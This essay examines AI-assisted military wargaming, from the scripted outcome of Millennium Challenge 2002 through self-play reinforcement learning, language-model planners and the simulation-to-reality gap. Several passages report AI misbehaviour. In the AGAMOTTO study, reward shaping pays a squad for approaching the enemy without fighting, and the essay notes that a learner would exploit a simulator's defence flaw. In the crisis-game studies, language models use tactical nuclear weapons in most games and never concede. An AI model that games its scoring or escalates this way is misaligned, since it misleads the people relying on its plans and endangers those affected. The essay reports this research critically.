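Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million exercise that combined a computer simulation with live troops. US Joint Forces Command ran it to test "rapid decisive operations", the idea that better information and precise weapons would let American forces defeat an enemy quickly. Retired Marine general Paul Van Riper led the opposing force, which represented a country much like Iran or Iraq.

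Van Riper received an ultimatum that amounted to a demand for surrender, and decided to strike first. *Millennium Challenge* (Zenko, 2015) describes missiles coming from the shore, commercial ships and low-flying aircraft while speedboats full of explosives rushed the fleet. The attack overwhelmed the fleet's defences and sank 19 ships, including the carrier, in perhaps ten minutes. The exercise's controllers then refloated the fleet.

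Van Riper's own report, *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002* (2002), gives details that the Pentagon declassified only in 2024. The controllers officially counted only four ships as destroyed, none of them a major warship. They based this figure on how many ships the American side needed to continue. Because of a flaw in the simulation, the American ships' missiles could not shoot down missiles launched from aircraft. But when an experienced naval officer removed every hit by an air-launched missile, only one more ship survived.

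Refloating the fleet was defensible because live troops were available for a landing only during a 36-hour window, and the exercise still had other things to test. The American players also learned from the defeat and fought off later attacks. Hanson argues that umpires may sometimes reverse a result, provided they record what happened and why, and that losing the lesson often does more harm than the reversal.

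The later restrictions are harder to defend. The controllers told the opposing force to leave air-defence weapons in the open where the Americans could destroy them, and forbade it to fire on transport aircraft. From 29 July they sent orders directly to Van Riper's chief of staff, and Van Riper stepped down as commander. When the American side could not gather enough strength to attack four islands at once, the controllers scripted the surrender of two. Senior officers nevertheless announced that the exercise had validated every major concept. The command later admitted in its final report that scripting had ensured an American victory.

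The exercise found weaknesses within days, but it did not validate either side's case. The scripted victory was not evidence that rapid decisive operations would work, and a single surprise attack in an imperfect simulation did not prove that the same attack would sink a real fleet. Van Riper was also an open sceptic who had set out to expose the concept's flaws. The controllers could have learned more by repeating the attack with different defences.

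Games can also mislead by making a weak idea look sound, and this error attracts less attention. In an exercise the year before, the controllers told Van Riper that the Americans had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although the American commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. Joint Forces Command then reported to Congress that the exercise supported its concepts. Rubel describes a similar problem in a 2000 Naval War College game, which seemed to show that faster command through computer networks would bring a crushing victory. That result depended on imaginary national leaders making decisions unrealistically fast.

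### What a game can and cannot prove

Rubel, who chaired the Naval War College's wargaming department, calls the knowledge wargames produce "indicative". A game can suggest possible events and links between causes and effects, but it can't establish how likely they are in a real war. Too much of war is unknown or depends on an opponent's choices, and players behave differently when no lives are at stake. They tend to take more risks, partly because the game ends and they don't need to save anything for the next day.

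Luck is also a problem, because most games are played only once. Rubel describes a teaching game in which a small force crippled a much larger fleet. The small force needed a one or a two on a ten-sided die to score a hit, a chance of 0.2, and it hit five times in a row. The chance of that is 0.2⁵ = 0.00032, or about 3 in 10,000. Someone who saw only this game might conclude that the small force had found a brilliant tactic. Replaying the game a thousand times would show that the result was a fluke, but it would not uncover a mistake in the rules.

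What a game can show also depends on how umpires decide the results. In what Rubel calls a rigidly assessed game, the rules determine every result, so analysts can work backwards from the outcome to its causes. In a freely assessed game, umpires use their judgement and may steer play towards events that the sponsor wants to examine. Such a game can still expose a gap in a plan, but it can't show who would win. Millennium Challenge began closer to a rigidly assessed game and ended as an extreme case of a freely assessed one.

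Games are therefore better at finding faults in plans than at proving that plans work. One plausible ambush shows that a plan needs an answer to ambushes, but a victory shows only that the plan beat one opponent under one set of rules. Even an apparent fault needs checking, as the dice rolls in the Midway wargame showed. Peter Perla, whose *The Art of Wargaming* (1990) is a standard text, recommends a continuous cycle of games, exercises with real forces and mathematical analysis, because each is of limited use alone.

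A correct finding also has to reach someone who will use it. *Validity and Utility of Wargaming* (2017), a report by a specialist working group, treats validity and utility as separate tests. A game is valid if its design suits the question, the players follow the design and the reporting is honest. It has utility if people with a stake in the result act on it. The Midway game produced a valid warning that was hardly acted on, whereas the 2001 exercise was acted on despite having little validity.

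### What the successful games had in common

The Newport and Liverpool programmes both played the same kinds of battle repeatedly. Newport's staff played enough small games to count the results. When the navy asked whether heavy cruisers should carry torpedoes, the college found that most of the torpedoes were still on board when the ship sank, and advised against them. AI players could make such repetition much easier.

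Both programmes also let the opponent win. Newport put students on each side and taught them to first ask what the enemy would want to do. This freedom was limited because Americans playing the Japanese still thought like Americans. In Liverpool, Admiral Max Horton, a former submarine commander who took over the Western Approaches in late 1942, is said to have played the U-boat against the Wrens and lost five times in a row.

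Liverpool and Newport both corrected their games with real data, but Liverpool received convoy reports every few weeks, while Newport had to wait for the yearly Fleet Problem. No American exercise could reveal the range of a Japanese torpedo. This difference in feedback probably explains much of how quickly Liverpool found new doctrine, and it would still matter if AI played the games.

Finally, both programmes trained the people who would do the fighting, so they could spread new ideas without first having to persuade headquarters with a report. This helped most with tactics, because training could spread a new formation through the fleet, while building carriers required a decision from someone with a budget. Newport kept its games and its students after 1934 but lost its influence over ship design once the navy's chief stopped listening to its advice.

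### How far to trust the record

These comparisons rest on a handful of games that became famous because of what happened afterwards. Nobody has a complete list of wargames with their recommendations and results. Some of Newport's records have disappeared. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Midway to Milliseconds* (2026), an advocacy paper, says that the Pentagon's central collection of wargames is full of half-documented exercises. Without fuller records, historians can't work out how often ideas that worked in a game also worked in war, or how often a game led planners to reject a good idea.

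Successful games are also more likely to be remembered. Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet in the war, told an audience at the Naval War College in 1960 that the games had left nothing in the war with Japan to surprise him. A well-known version of the remark excepts the suicide attacks by Japanese pilots. This praise from a former student is generous and leaves out the torpedoes. Roberts's unit has had a similar advantage, since its side won and its members survived to describe its work. If a game had persuaded a navy to adopt a poor tactic, fewer people would have been willing to write about it, and the officers who trusted it most might not have survived.

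## How AI systems search for new ways of fighting

AI systems can now play both sides of a wargame, so an armed force can replay a game many times, as the staffs at Newport and Liverpool found helpful, without taking up its officers' time. Researchers mainly use two methods. In *self-play reinforcement learning*, a program improves by playing copies of itself. In *language-model planning*, a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) drafts plans in words, and other software checks and scores them.

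### Self-play

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Self-play gives it an opponent that improves at the same rate:

1. The program starts by playing both sides more or less at random.
2. After each game, it shifts towards the choices that led to better results.
3. Both sides then use the improved version and play again, often for millions of games.

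When a program trains against versions of itself, a tactic that beat an earlier version stops working once the opponent learns to counter it, so the program has to find a better one. It gets no examples of good play, and it sometimes settles on moves that human experts have dismissed.

*Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker* (Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, 2019) describes Pluribus, a program that learned six-player poker by playing against itself. It used a close relative of reinforcement learning that keeps a running total of "regret" for each action. After a practice hand, the program calculates how much better or worse each alternative action would have done and adds the difference to that action's total. If the totals in some situation are 300 for calling, 100 for raising and below zero for folding, then next time the program calls with probability 300 / (300 + 100) = 75%, raises with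 probability 25% and never folds.

Pluribus developed a basic poker strategy in eight days on one server by playing against itself, without learning from any human games. It then played 10,000 hands against top professionals, five at a time, and won by enough that luck was an unlikely explanation. It also made "donk bets" far more often than the professionals did. In a donk bet, a player calls in one round of betting and then opens the betting in the next, which poker lore treated as a beginner's mistake.

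Poker is like war in that the players hide information and bluff, but its rules are complete, a hand takes seconds and the chips give an exact score. A military planner would have to build a simulator to supply the rules and then decide what to reward.

### Reinforcement learning in a small battle

*AGAMOTTO* (Corbett, 2026) describes an attempt at the US Army Cyber Institute to give the leader of a small unit a computer-generated plan within six hours, using a gaming computer that cost $4,000 to $5,000. A simulated squad of about ten soldiers attacked an enemy squad of similar size in a digital copy of a mock village at the Army's training centre in California. Only the attackers learned, so this was reinforcement learning without self-play.

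The attackers gained 5 points for destroying the enemy squad and lost 5 if the enemy destroyed theirs. They also gained about half a point for each enemy soldier killed and lost about the same for each of their own. Since a squad moving at random might never meet the enemy, the attackers also received 0.002 points whenever they moved closer.

Corbett tried five versions of the training, with the simulation running at 50 times normal speed. All finished in under four hours, but none reached the ratio of enemy losses to friendly survival that counted as success. In the version with the highest average reward, 8.66 points, neither side lost anyone.

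Corbett thinks the training settled too early on routes that were only locally good. The scoring may also have contributed, because it gave the program little incentive to start a fight. Over a full attempt of 5,000 steps, a squad could collect up to 5,000 × 0.002 = 10 points just by approaching, while killing all ten enemies was worth 5 + (10 × 0.45) = 9.5.

Corbett proposes starting from the leader's plan and letting the program improve it. This is still untested, but it would probably save a lot of time. However, the search would begin near an idea a human already had, which is a drawback if the purpose is to find a new way of fighting.

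### Language-model planning

A language model has already absorbed much of what people have written about war, so it does not have to discover flanking attacks by accident. It is less reliable with distances, ammunition and timing, and can write a convincing plan that no aircraft could fly. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *IFPV*, deal with this by dividing the work among several software agents:

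1. The commander states the aim in ordinary language, and an agent called Pathfinder proposes several routes around the known threats.
2. An agent called Analyst estimates each route's chance of success, likely losses and time.
3. An agent called Planner turns the routes into timed orders for every aircraft.
4. A rule checker looks for impossible orders and returns any errors to Planner for repair.
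5. A simulator plays the finished plan repeatedly against an opponent and ranks it against other plans by success, cost and how closely the aircraft kept to their planned paths.

In this system, the model revises any plan that breaks a rule. The simulated battles only help people choose among finished plans, although Huang and colleagues suggest that the results could also be used to improve the planner.

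The test was simple by military standards. Bombers and fighters had to destroy a command centre behind layers of air defence on a two-dimensional map, and each battle lasted at most 20 simulated seconds. Against a basic opponent, the full team of agents succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 72% for a single language model that wrote the whole plan in one go. Without Pathfinder, the team's success rate fell to 65%, below that of the single model.

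The researchers also trained a small language model to predict where the attacking aircraft would go and direct the defences accordingly. Against this tougher opponent, the full team succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 49% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro working alone.

These figures depend heavily on the opponent. In the easier of two scenarios, Gemini's plans succeeded every time when a general-purpose model ran the defence, but only 48% of the time against the specially trained one. Predicting the attacker's movements could also weaken the defence. When the researchers trained the predictor in the standard way, one attack plan's success rate rose from 62% to 90%, apparently because decoys misled the defence. A later version gave more weight to the bombers' movements and cut the rate to 53%.

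Huang and colleagues also asked human experts to rank seven of the system's plans. The experts' order matched the simulator's except that they swapped the top two, so simulation added little to expert judgement for these seven plans. Simulation would be more useful for ranking 700 plans, because no group of experts would have time to read them all.

In the better plans, one aircraft distracted the defences while the bombers took a safer route to the target. Air forces have used decoys this way for generations, so the result shows competent planning more than invention.

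### Running games faster

Claims about military AI often fail to distinguish between running war games faster, choosing better among known options, and producing a new concept that a force then uses. The public evidence is strongest for faster war games.

The best-known project is GenWar, at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory (APL). It connects language models to AFSIM, a simulation that the US military already uses to model weapons and battles. Normally an analyst writes how each side's forces should behave, turns this into code and studies the simulation's output. In GenWar, a language model can do that work, and either people or models can play each side.

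Johns Hopkins APL's *Generative AI Wargaming Promises to Accelerate Mission Analysis* projects that generative AI could cut the time needed to plan and run a wargame from months to a few days. This claim has been widely repeated, but the team had demonstrated only that it could set up a new scenario in less than two weeks.

By early 2026, GenWar could also produce a ruling on a player's move in about a minute. *Next-Gen Lab Uses Advanced AI and Wargaming To Evolve Warfighting Strategies*, from the military electronics trade association AFCEA, compares this with traditional modelling that takes months. But the longer studies go into much more detail, and APL does not expect GenWar to replace them.

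A test at the US Army's staff college in November 2025 provides a more direct comparison. Two groups of 16 officers used a language model to judge the results of a simulated campaign in the Pacific. The two groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while groups working by hand completed one or two each. Small Wars Journal's *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College*, written by instructors and students at the college, calls this a fivefold gain. If nine is the combined total, each group completed four or five turns, a gain of between twofold and fivefold.

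The model ran many random variations within each of the nine turns, so the article argues that they amounted to 900 turns. But the variations did not explore 900 different decisions. The officers also had to correct the model several times, for instance when it underestimated how many missiles the enemy could fire at once. Earlier versions had favoured the American side.

The US Air Force has the most ambitious plans for fast simulation. In November 2025 it asked companies for ideas for a system called WarMatrix, in which autonomous software agents would represent "every entity" in a war and react to events as they happened. Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that the agents should be able to play against each other, against people or on teams with people. The Air Force wanted simulations that could run up to 10,000 times faster than real time, according to DefenseScoop (2025). At that speed,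 a 30-day campaign would take a little over four minutes.

WarMatrix was first used in a two-week wargame that ended on 27 March 2026. More than 150 people took part, and they got through just over six days of simulated fighting, according to the U.S. Air Force's *USAF GE 26 showcases new AI-enabled WarMatrix wargaming capability*. The game ran slower than a real war because senior officers were there to discuss their choices, which takes time however fast the computer is. A force that wanted the full 10,000-fold gain would have to let machines make most of the decisions on both sides.

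In August 2026, the software company Code Metal won an $80 million contract to develop the system. Fore (2026) writes in *Code Metal lands $80 million Pentagon deal to modernize military wargaming* that the company's work should let planners complete analyses in days instead of months. The contract is expected to produce this speedup, but it has not yet been measured.

### Choosing better among known options

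A faster game is useful only if it leads to better decisions, and most of the public evidence on that comes from simulations like IFPV's. In a practical example from the staff college test, the model flagged in the sixth turn that a supply base was going to run out of fuel, which the officers planning supplies had missed. The participants report that groups using AI identified 40% more risks and alternative courses of action than groups without it.

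Thunderforge, a project of the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, uses AI mainly to look for oversights such as the fuel shortage. Its software agents examine a war plan from the viewpoints of different forces, such as air or cyber, and flag weaknesses human planners may have missed. beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames* reports that US Indo-Pacific Command tried some of these functions in a tabletop exercise in June 2025, when the project was at an early stage. The account does not compare the resulting plans with plans that staff made without AI.

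Scale AI, a contractor on Thunderforge, describes American wargaming experiments with AI as "small and disconnected". The company would profit from a larger effort, but the description fits the published tests fairly well.

The Army Research Laboratory included its experimental planner, COA-GPT ("COA" stands for "course of action"), in a large exercise in California in July 2026. The aim, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*, is to cut planning time from days or hours to seconds. Even if COA-GPT achieves this, faster drafting would be little evidence that commanders end up with better plans.

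The clearest public test under way is the Marine Corps "Mindgame" tournament, in which military personnel and defence civilians play a digital wargame against AI, with scenarios involving drone swarms and carrier strike groups. Strategy Robot, a company Sandholm founded, built the AI opponent. Harper (2026) reports in *Military service members to square off against AI in 'Mindgame' tournament* that the opponent generates and adapts its own courses of action rather than following a script. Between games, players can ask a language model about their mistakes.

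The tournament is scheduled to run from 1 December 2026 to 1 April 2027, and no results were public in its first days. If the AI wins consistently, that will be good evidence that it makes better choices than these players under the rules of this software. If the organisers also published the games, experts could see whether the AI won by using standard tactics quickly and accurately, or by using tactics they would have rejected, as the poker professionals had rejected the donk bet.

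### Producing a new concept that a force uses

AI that makes better choices within a game could improve a force's tactics without changing its way of fighting. To shorten the search stage of the exploitation lag, AI would have to produce an operational concept that people had missed or dismissed. The lag as a whole would shorten only if the force then used that concept.

Eliahu Niewood, who directs the US Air Force's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the service was using AI tools to explore concepts of operations for American forces and planned to do the same for the enemy side. A concept of operations describes how forces would carry out a particular mission and is usually narrower than a doctrine. Losey (2026) reports in *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* that Niewood also said the service did not really know how to include the fog of war, the confusion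 and missing information that commanders face. AI imitations of individual commanders might help with this.

Some of the most effective military concepts in history, including the one behind the German breakthrough of 1940, worked largely by confusing enemy commanders. A simulator in which both sides always know what is happening would undervalue such concepts, and the search might discard them.

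In early 2026, APL researchers were still studying how well language models could play in wargames, and they considered imitating a real adversary much harder. Bob Chalmers, the technical lead of the work that became GenWar, has suggested that AI may eventually devise strategies people would not think of, by trying thousands of variations where a staff would compare three. This hope is reasonable, but if the variations all start from a familiar plan, they may contain nothing new.

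In January 2026, the Pentagon announced two projects that come closer to making new military concepts their purpose. Both are among the seven "pace-setting projects" in its wider AI strategy. Swarm Forge is meant to discover, test and spread new ways of fighting with AI-enabled weapons. Ender's Foundry is meant to improve AI-enabled simulation and shorten the cycle of simulating something, building it and using it.

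Swarm Forge focuses on groups of small drones that coordinate with each other. According to its request for proposals, the United States had neither enough drones nor the doctrine to use them in large numbers. Companies were to bring their drones to quarterly trials called Crucibles. The aim was to produce "validated swarm packages" of equipment, software and tactics ready for operational units within 90 days, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon preparing for drone swarm ‘crucible’* (2026).

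The same trial would generate tactics, test them with real drones and prepare equipment for delivery, three stages of the lag that usually happen separately. But the request did not explain how the project would develop the missing doctrine, and it set the minimum for a swarm at only four drones in the air at once.

A demonstration in Florida in January 2026 used four drones, some carrying explosives, against a column of inflatable tanks. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative* reports that the Pentagon selected 25 companies for the next trial, on 22–26 June. Lockheed Martin says its software showed both offensive and defensive swarm behaviour there. This vendor's account does not show that any unit received a package or that the trial produced a tactic new to the military.

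Even less public information is available about Ender's Foundry. Potomac Officers Club's *Agent Network*, a mid-2026 survey of the seven projects, states what Ender's Foundry is for but does not mention anything being delivered.

None of these programmes has publicly credited AI with a new concept that a force went on to use. This is weaker evidence than it would be in a civilian field, since a military with a valuable new concept would have good reason to hide it. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a planning system and note that security restrictions make it difficult to judge how mature existing ones are.

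It would also be hard to assign credit for a new concept. A staff might read a hundred machine drafts, combine parts of three and add an idea from an old exercise. Convincing evidence of the AI's role would have to include records of what the planners had already considered, what the AI proposed and what the force then did differently. Without those records, people could mistake the first AI-made concept for a human one, or a company could claim credit for something officers already knew.

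### How quickly general problem-solving is improving

The lack of a known case is weak evidence that none will appear soon, because the underlying models are improving quickly. One measure of this progress is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small computer games that come without instructions. A player has to experiment to learn the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. This resembles looking for a use for a new weapon more than most AI tests do, because most tests state the problem at the start.

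When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the leading AI models scored below 1%. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 79% on the standard set-up.

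Published military tests can therefore go out of date within months. The general-purpose models in the IFPV experiment predate these systems, and newer ones might well write better plans without a team of specialised agents to help. AGAMOTTO's squad began with no knowledge of tactics, so its failure is weak evidence of what a current language model could do given the same village and six hours.

Solving an unfamiliar game still differs from finding a new way to fight. The games respond immediately and correctly to every action, so a player can discard a wrong idea within seconds. A simulator can give an armed force feedback that quickly, but its rules are partly guesses about weapons and enemies. AI systems with better general problem-solving would propose more ways of fighting, and probably more original ones, but the force would still need evidence from outside the simulator before relying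 on any of them in a war.

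## Why a plan that wins in simulation may fail in war

The *simulation-to-reality gap* is the difference between how a plan or policy performs in a simulation and how it performs in the world. In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a program has learned for choosing its next action. The smaller the gap, the more of the validation stage a computer can take over. If the gap is small, an armed force could find a new operational concept and have good evidence for it within days. If it is large, a faster search mostly produces more plans that still need testing with people and equipment.

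Simulations of war go wrong in three main ways:

- *Physics and sensors*: the simulator may misjudge how tightly a drone can turn or how far away a radar will detect it.
- *The aggregate effects of combat*: when thousands of people fight for days, orders go astray, vehicles break down and some units give up long before they run out of soldiers. Military writers call the build-up of small mishaps "friction".
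- *The enemy's choices*: a real opponent may do something the simulated one never does, especially after seeing the plan in action.

Engineers can reduce errors in a simulation's physics by measuring real equipment repeatedly, but nobody can rerun a battle to measure the effect of morale. An enemy also has good reason to avoid doing what the simulation predicts.

### The "base of sand"

The best-known criticism of combat models came from people who built them. In *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) wrote that many of the Pentagon's models rested on "a base of sand". They argued that the Pentagon focused too much on faster computers and on linking its models, and far too little on whether the models' assumptions about combat were true.

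Ground-combat simulations typically calculated losses in great detail but reduced command, tactics and strategy to stereotypes hidden in the data. The models understated the effect of surprise, speed and flank attacks, so officers who trained on them came to believe that an attack fails without a large advantage in numbers. Some models also averaged the terrain within each hexagon of the map, which wrongly taught officers that certain regions were impassable. A planner using such a model might well have rejected the German attack of 1940, which relied on surprise and went through the Ardennes.

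Adding detail to the models did not solve the problem. Some detailed models predicted loss rates far higher than any in history. When NATO leaders asked in 1989 how few divisions could hold their front, analysts' answers ranged from 15 to 45. In November 1990, as the United States considered a ground offensive against Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

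Davis and Blumenthal blamed institutions as well as science. A military organisation might accept a new model because it produced the same results as the old one faster, or because it made a favoured weapon look effective. AI trained in such a model would learn the organisation's preferences as if they were facts about war.

The complaint dates back to at least the 1970s. The Dupuy Institute's *Wargaming Multi-Domain Battle* (2017) reports that in 1975 Stockfisch, the critic of the Army's helicopter studies, urged RAND's clients to move talent from building models to field testing. In 1980 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, called the scientific understanding of conventional war "relatively primitive".

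A simple model shows how much can depend on one poorly understood assumption. During the First World War, the engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed that each side in a firefight loses soldiers at a rate proportional to the number of enemies shooting at it. If the two sides are equally skilled and have A and B soldiers left, A² − B² stays constant throughout the fight. If 1,000 soldiers fight 800, the constant is 1,000² − 800² = 360,000.

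If the smaller force fights to the last soldier, the larger one ends with √360,000 = 600 soldiers and has lost 400. If the smaller force instead retreats after losing 30% of its soldiers, it has 560 left, and the larger one has √(360,000 + 560²) ≈ 821, a loss of only about 179. Assuming a retreat therefore cuts the winner's predicted losses by more than half. Yet the Dupuy Institute knows of only two studies since 1954 of why units are forced to stop attacking or defending, and finds that most models treat the question superficially. It also reports the political scientist Stephen Biddle's argument that nobody has found empirical support for Lanchester's theory itself.

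Some things have improved since 1991. Computers can run far more variations, and designers pay more attention to how commanders get information. Davis, Blumenthal and Gaver, in *Combat Modeling Issues*, noted that the Pentagon had recognised the need to represent communications and surveillance in its next generation of models. Progress on human factors has been slower. Davis (2010), in *Paradigm-Level Issues in M&S*, was still urging modellers to include them and to take uncertainty seriously, and observed that common organisational practice worked against both. ("M&S" stands for modelling and simulation.)

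In 2018, Army modellers published a partial rebuttal of the Dupuy Institute's criticism. The institute has a stake in this argument because its founder, Trevor Dupuy, spent decades promoting models based on historical battles. Even so, a better computer can't easily make up for a shortage of data on how units behave in combat.

### How search magnifies a simulator's errors

A planner that simulates thousands of plans and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to choose one whose score is too high. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse.

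Suppose the true values of the available plans follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The simulator's score for a plan is its true value plus an error, which follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of s. Let m(N) be the expected maximum of N random draws from a standard bell curve.

1. The scores have a standard deviation of √(1 + s²), so the best of N scores is on average m(N) × √(1 + s²).
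2. On average, only 1/(1 + s²) of a plan's score comes from its true value. The rest is error.
3. Multiplying the two gives the expected true value of the best-looking plan: m(N)/√(1 + s²).

| Plans tried | Perfect simulator | s = 1.5 | s = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 2.7 | 1.5 |

With s = 3, the highest-scoring of 1,000 plans has an average score of about 10.2 but a true value of about 1.0. Trying a million plans raises the score to about 15.4 and the true value to only 1.5, so the gap between them grows from about 9 to 14. Halving the error gives a true value of 1.8 with only 1,000 plans. Matching that with search alone would take close to 100 million plans.

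I chose s = 3 as an illustration, since nobody has measured s for a campaign simulator. The formula also assumes that the errors are independent of each other and of the plans' true values. If the simulator overrates every plan that relies on jamming radar, for example, the search will fill the shortlist with those plans. An error that raises every plan's score equally wouldn't affect the ranking.

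Assuming that the simulator's errors follow a bell curve may also understate the problem. If the simulator vastly overrates a few plans, perhaps because of a bug, a large enough search will favour those plans, and the winner's true value can fall back towards the average. Reinforcement learning may find such errors faster than random sampling, because it moves towards whatever scores well. A program playing the opposing side in Millennium Challenge 2002 would probably have learned to launch every missile from aircraft, because of the flaw in the simulated ships' defences.

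Running the same plan through a simulation many times does not correct errors in the simulation's rules. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, compare repeated runs to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

### From simulated dogfights to real aircraft

Air combat provides some of the best evidence that AI skills learned in simulation can work on real equipment. In August 2020 DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16 fighters. The winning program, from the small company Heron Systems, had learned through reinforcement learning and then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0.

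The contest favoured the program in some ways. The program was given its opponent's exact position, while the pilot had to look for the other aircraft through a virtual-reality headset. The fights allowed only guns, and the program won partly through head-on attacks at close range, which Air Force training rules forbid because of the risk of collision.

DARPA and the Air Force then moved to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that a computer can fly while safety pilots sit in the cockpit. AI programs first flew it in December 2022, over California. DARPA reported some differences from the simulated results but no major problems. Over 21 flights up to September 2023, the teams changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. By then the X-62A had fought practice dogfights against a crewed F-16, and the two had come within 2,000 feet of each other at a combined speed of about 1,200 miles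 per hour.

The safety pilots did not have to take over during the dogfights. When DARPA announced the flights in April 2024, it did not say which side had won. The flights are therefore good evidence that the programs could control a real fighter in combat manoeuvres, but not that they could beat human pilots. It took three years to get from the simulated victory to a dogfight between real aircraft.

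### Drone racing against champions

*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) gives fuller results for a drone called Swift, which raced three human champions over three laps of a 75-metre indoor track. Swift won 5 of 9 races against one champion, 4 of 7 against another and 6 of 9 against the third, or 15 of 25 in all. It also set the fastest time, by half a second.

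A program trained purely in simulation would have raced poorly, so Kaufmann and colleagues flew the drone round the real track while outside cameras recorded its exact position. They needed only a small amount of real flight data to measure where the simulator had been wrong about how the drone moved and estimated its own position. They then added these errors to the simulation and trained the program further.

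In April 2025 a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. It used a single onboard camera and, unlike Swift, had no help from outside cameras at any stage. Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues (2026) explain in *MonoRace* that they trained it on many simulated drones, varying properties such as drag and motor power, often by 40% or 50%, so a policy that depended on one exact value would have crashed in training.

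The simulator predicted lap times well, but it was worse at predicting crashes because it did not accurately model the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. In simulation, all the team's programs finished about 90% of their runs. The most cautious program came close to this in reality, with 38 successes in 43 flights, but the one that won the time trial finished only 5 of 7. Both crashes happened when hard manoeuvres pushed the drone's motion sensor beyond its range.

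The tournament results also need careful interpretation. The drone's best time was 16.56 seconds, and no human pilot finished in under 19 seconds in the knockout rounds. But none of the three champions recorded a finishing time when racing against the drone, and the drone didn't record one in the final either.

The AI drones had more trouble with other drones than with the track. Swift had no information about its opponent, and collisions with the opponent caused 4 of its 10 defeats. The Delft drone could not detect other drones either and flew into one in a four-drone race. In January 2026 the human champion Minchan Kim beat another team's AI drone 5–4 in Abu Dhabi. DroneDJ (2026) reports that the drone clipped a gate in the deciding race. Dajani (2026), in *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*, writes that few people in the arena had expected a human to win.

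### Why flying transfers more easily than a campaign

The equations of flight are well known and do not change when a drone learns to exploit them. A lap takes seconds, success is easy to measure and a crash does little harm. Swift's dataset included 483 laps from one week, more than enough to show where the simulator was wrong.

A campaign planner has nothing similar. In *Air Dominance Through Machine Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained AI for RAND to plan attacks on air defences in AFSIM, the military simulator behind the newer GenWar project. The simulated strike aircraft learned to cooperate with jammers and decoys. But Zhang and colleagues point out that air forces have flown few such missions for real, and almost all of them succeeded. A program cannot learn what makes a mission fail from data with hardly any failures.

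Training on many versions of the simulator might still help, as it did for the Delft drone. A planner could vary morale, losses and the speed of enemy decisions, and keep only plans that win under most of the assumptions. Davis and Blumenthal wanted analysts to use models in roughly this way, to explore possibilities instead of producing a single answer. But it is hard to know how widely to vary the assumptions. The Delft team had measured its drone's motors and could guess how wrong the measurements might be. Nobody knows whether an army's willingness to fight might differ from an estimate by 20% or by a factor of five, and few plans would win in every case.

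### Language models as stand-ins for the enemy

Self-play produces an opponent that is good at winning in the simulator but may act quite unlike a human enemy. Language models seem more promising for imitating human commanders, but they differ from people in ways that could mislead a planner.

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) gave the same imaginary crisis near Taiwan to 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, and to three OpenAI models. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The more capable GPT-4 and GPT-4o matched the experts on only 10 and 9. Telling a model that all its players were pacifists, or that all were aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to its choices, which is a serious weakness if the model is meant to stand in for a particular general.

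Those models are now old, but more capable models still seem to have the problem. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) reports that people and language models play standard strategic games differently, and that the differences have persisted across model generations and prompting methods. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) describes research finding that more capable models make more predictable choices. A search could learn to exploit a predictable opponent with a trick that a human staff would notice.

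In *Not Yet* (2026), people beat language models in a tournament of Colonel Blotto, a game in which players divide limited resources among several contests. The best human entries were strong in five contests and kept some resources in four weaker ones, while the models tended to choose obvious numerical patterns. The newest models might do better.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 crisis games. Claude Sonnet 4 used tactical nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini 3 Flash in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. No model ever chose any of the eight available kinds of concession, which ranged from a minor one to complete surrender. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline, although the deadline scenarios also differed in other ways.

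If this reluctance to concede extends to conventional war, a simulator with such players would undervalue any plan that works by persuading the enemy to give up. In a simulation of the 1940 campaign, players like Payne's might have kept fighting instead of signing an armistice as France did, making the German plan look much worse than it was.

Researchers disagree about why the models escalate. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, point to the training texts, which contain much more about threats and resolve than about ending a war or accepting defeat. They argue that games between language models provide evidence about the models but little about human opponents. League and Dawson suspect the design of the games. In their own tests, two imaginary nuclear powers avoided war until League and Dawson gave one of them the explicit aim of settling a border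 dispute on its terms. They ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let players write their own moves, so they can't say which difference mattered.

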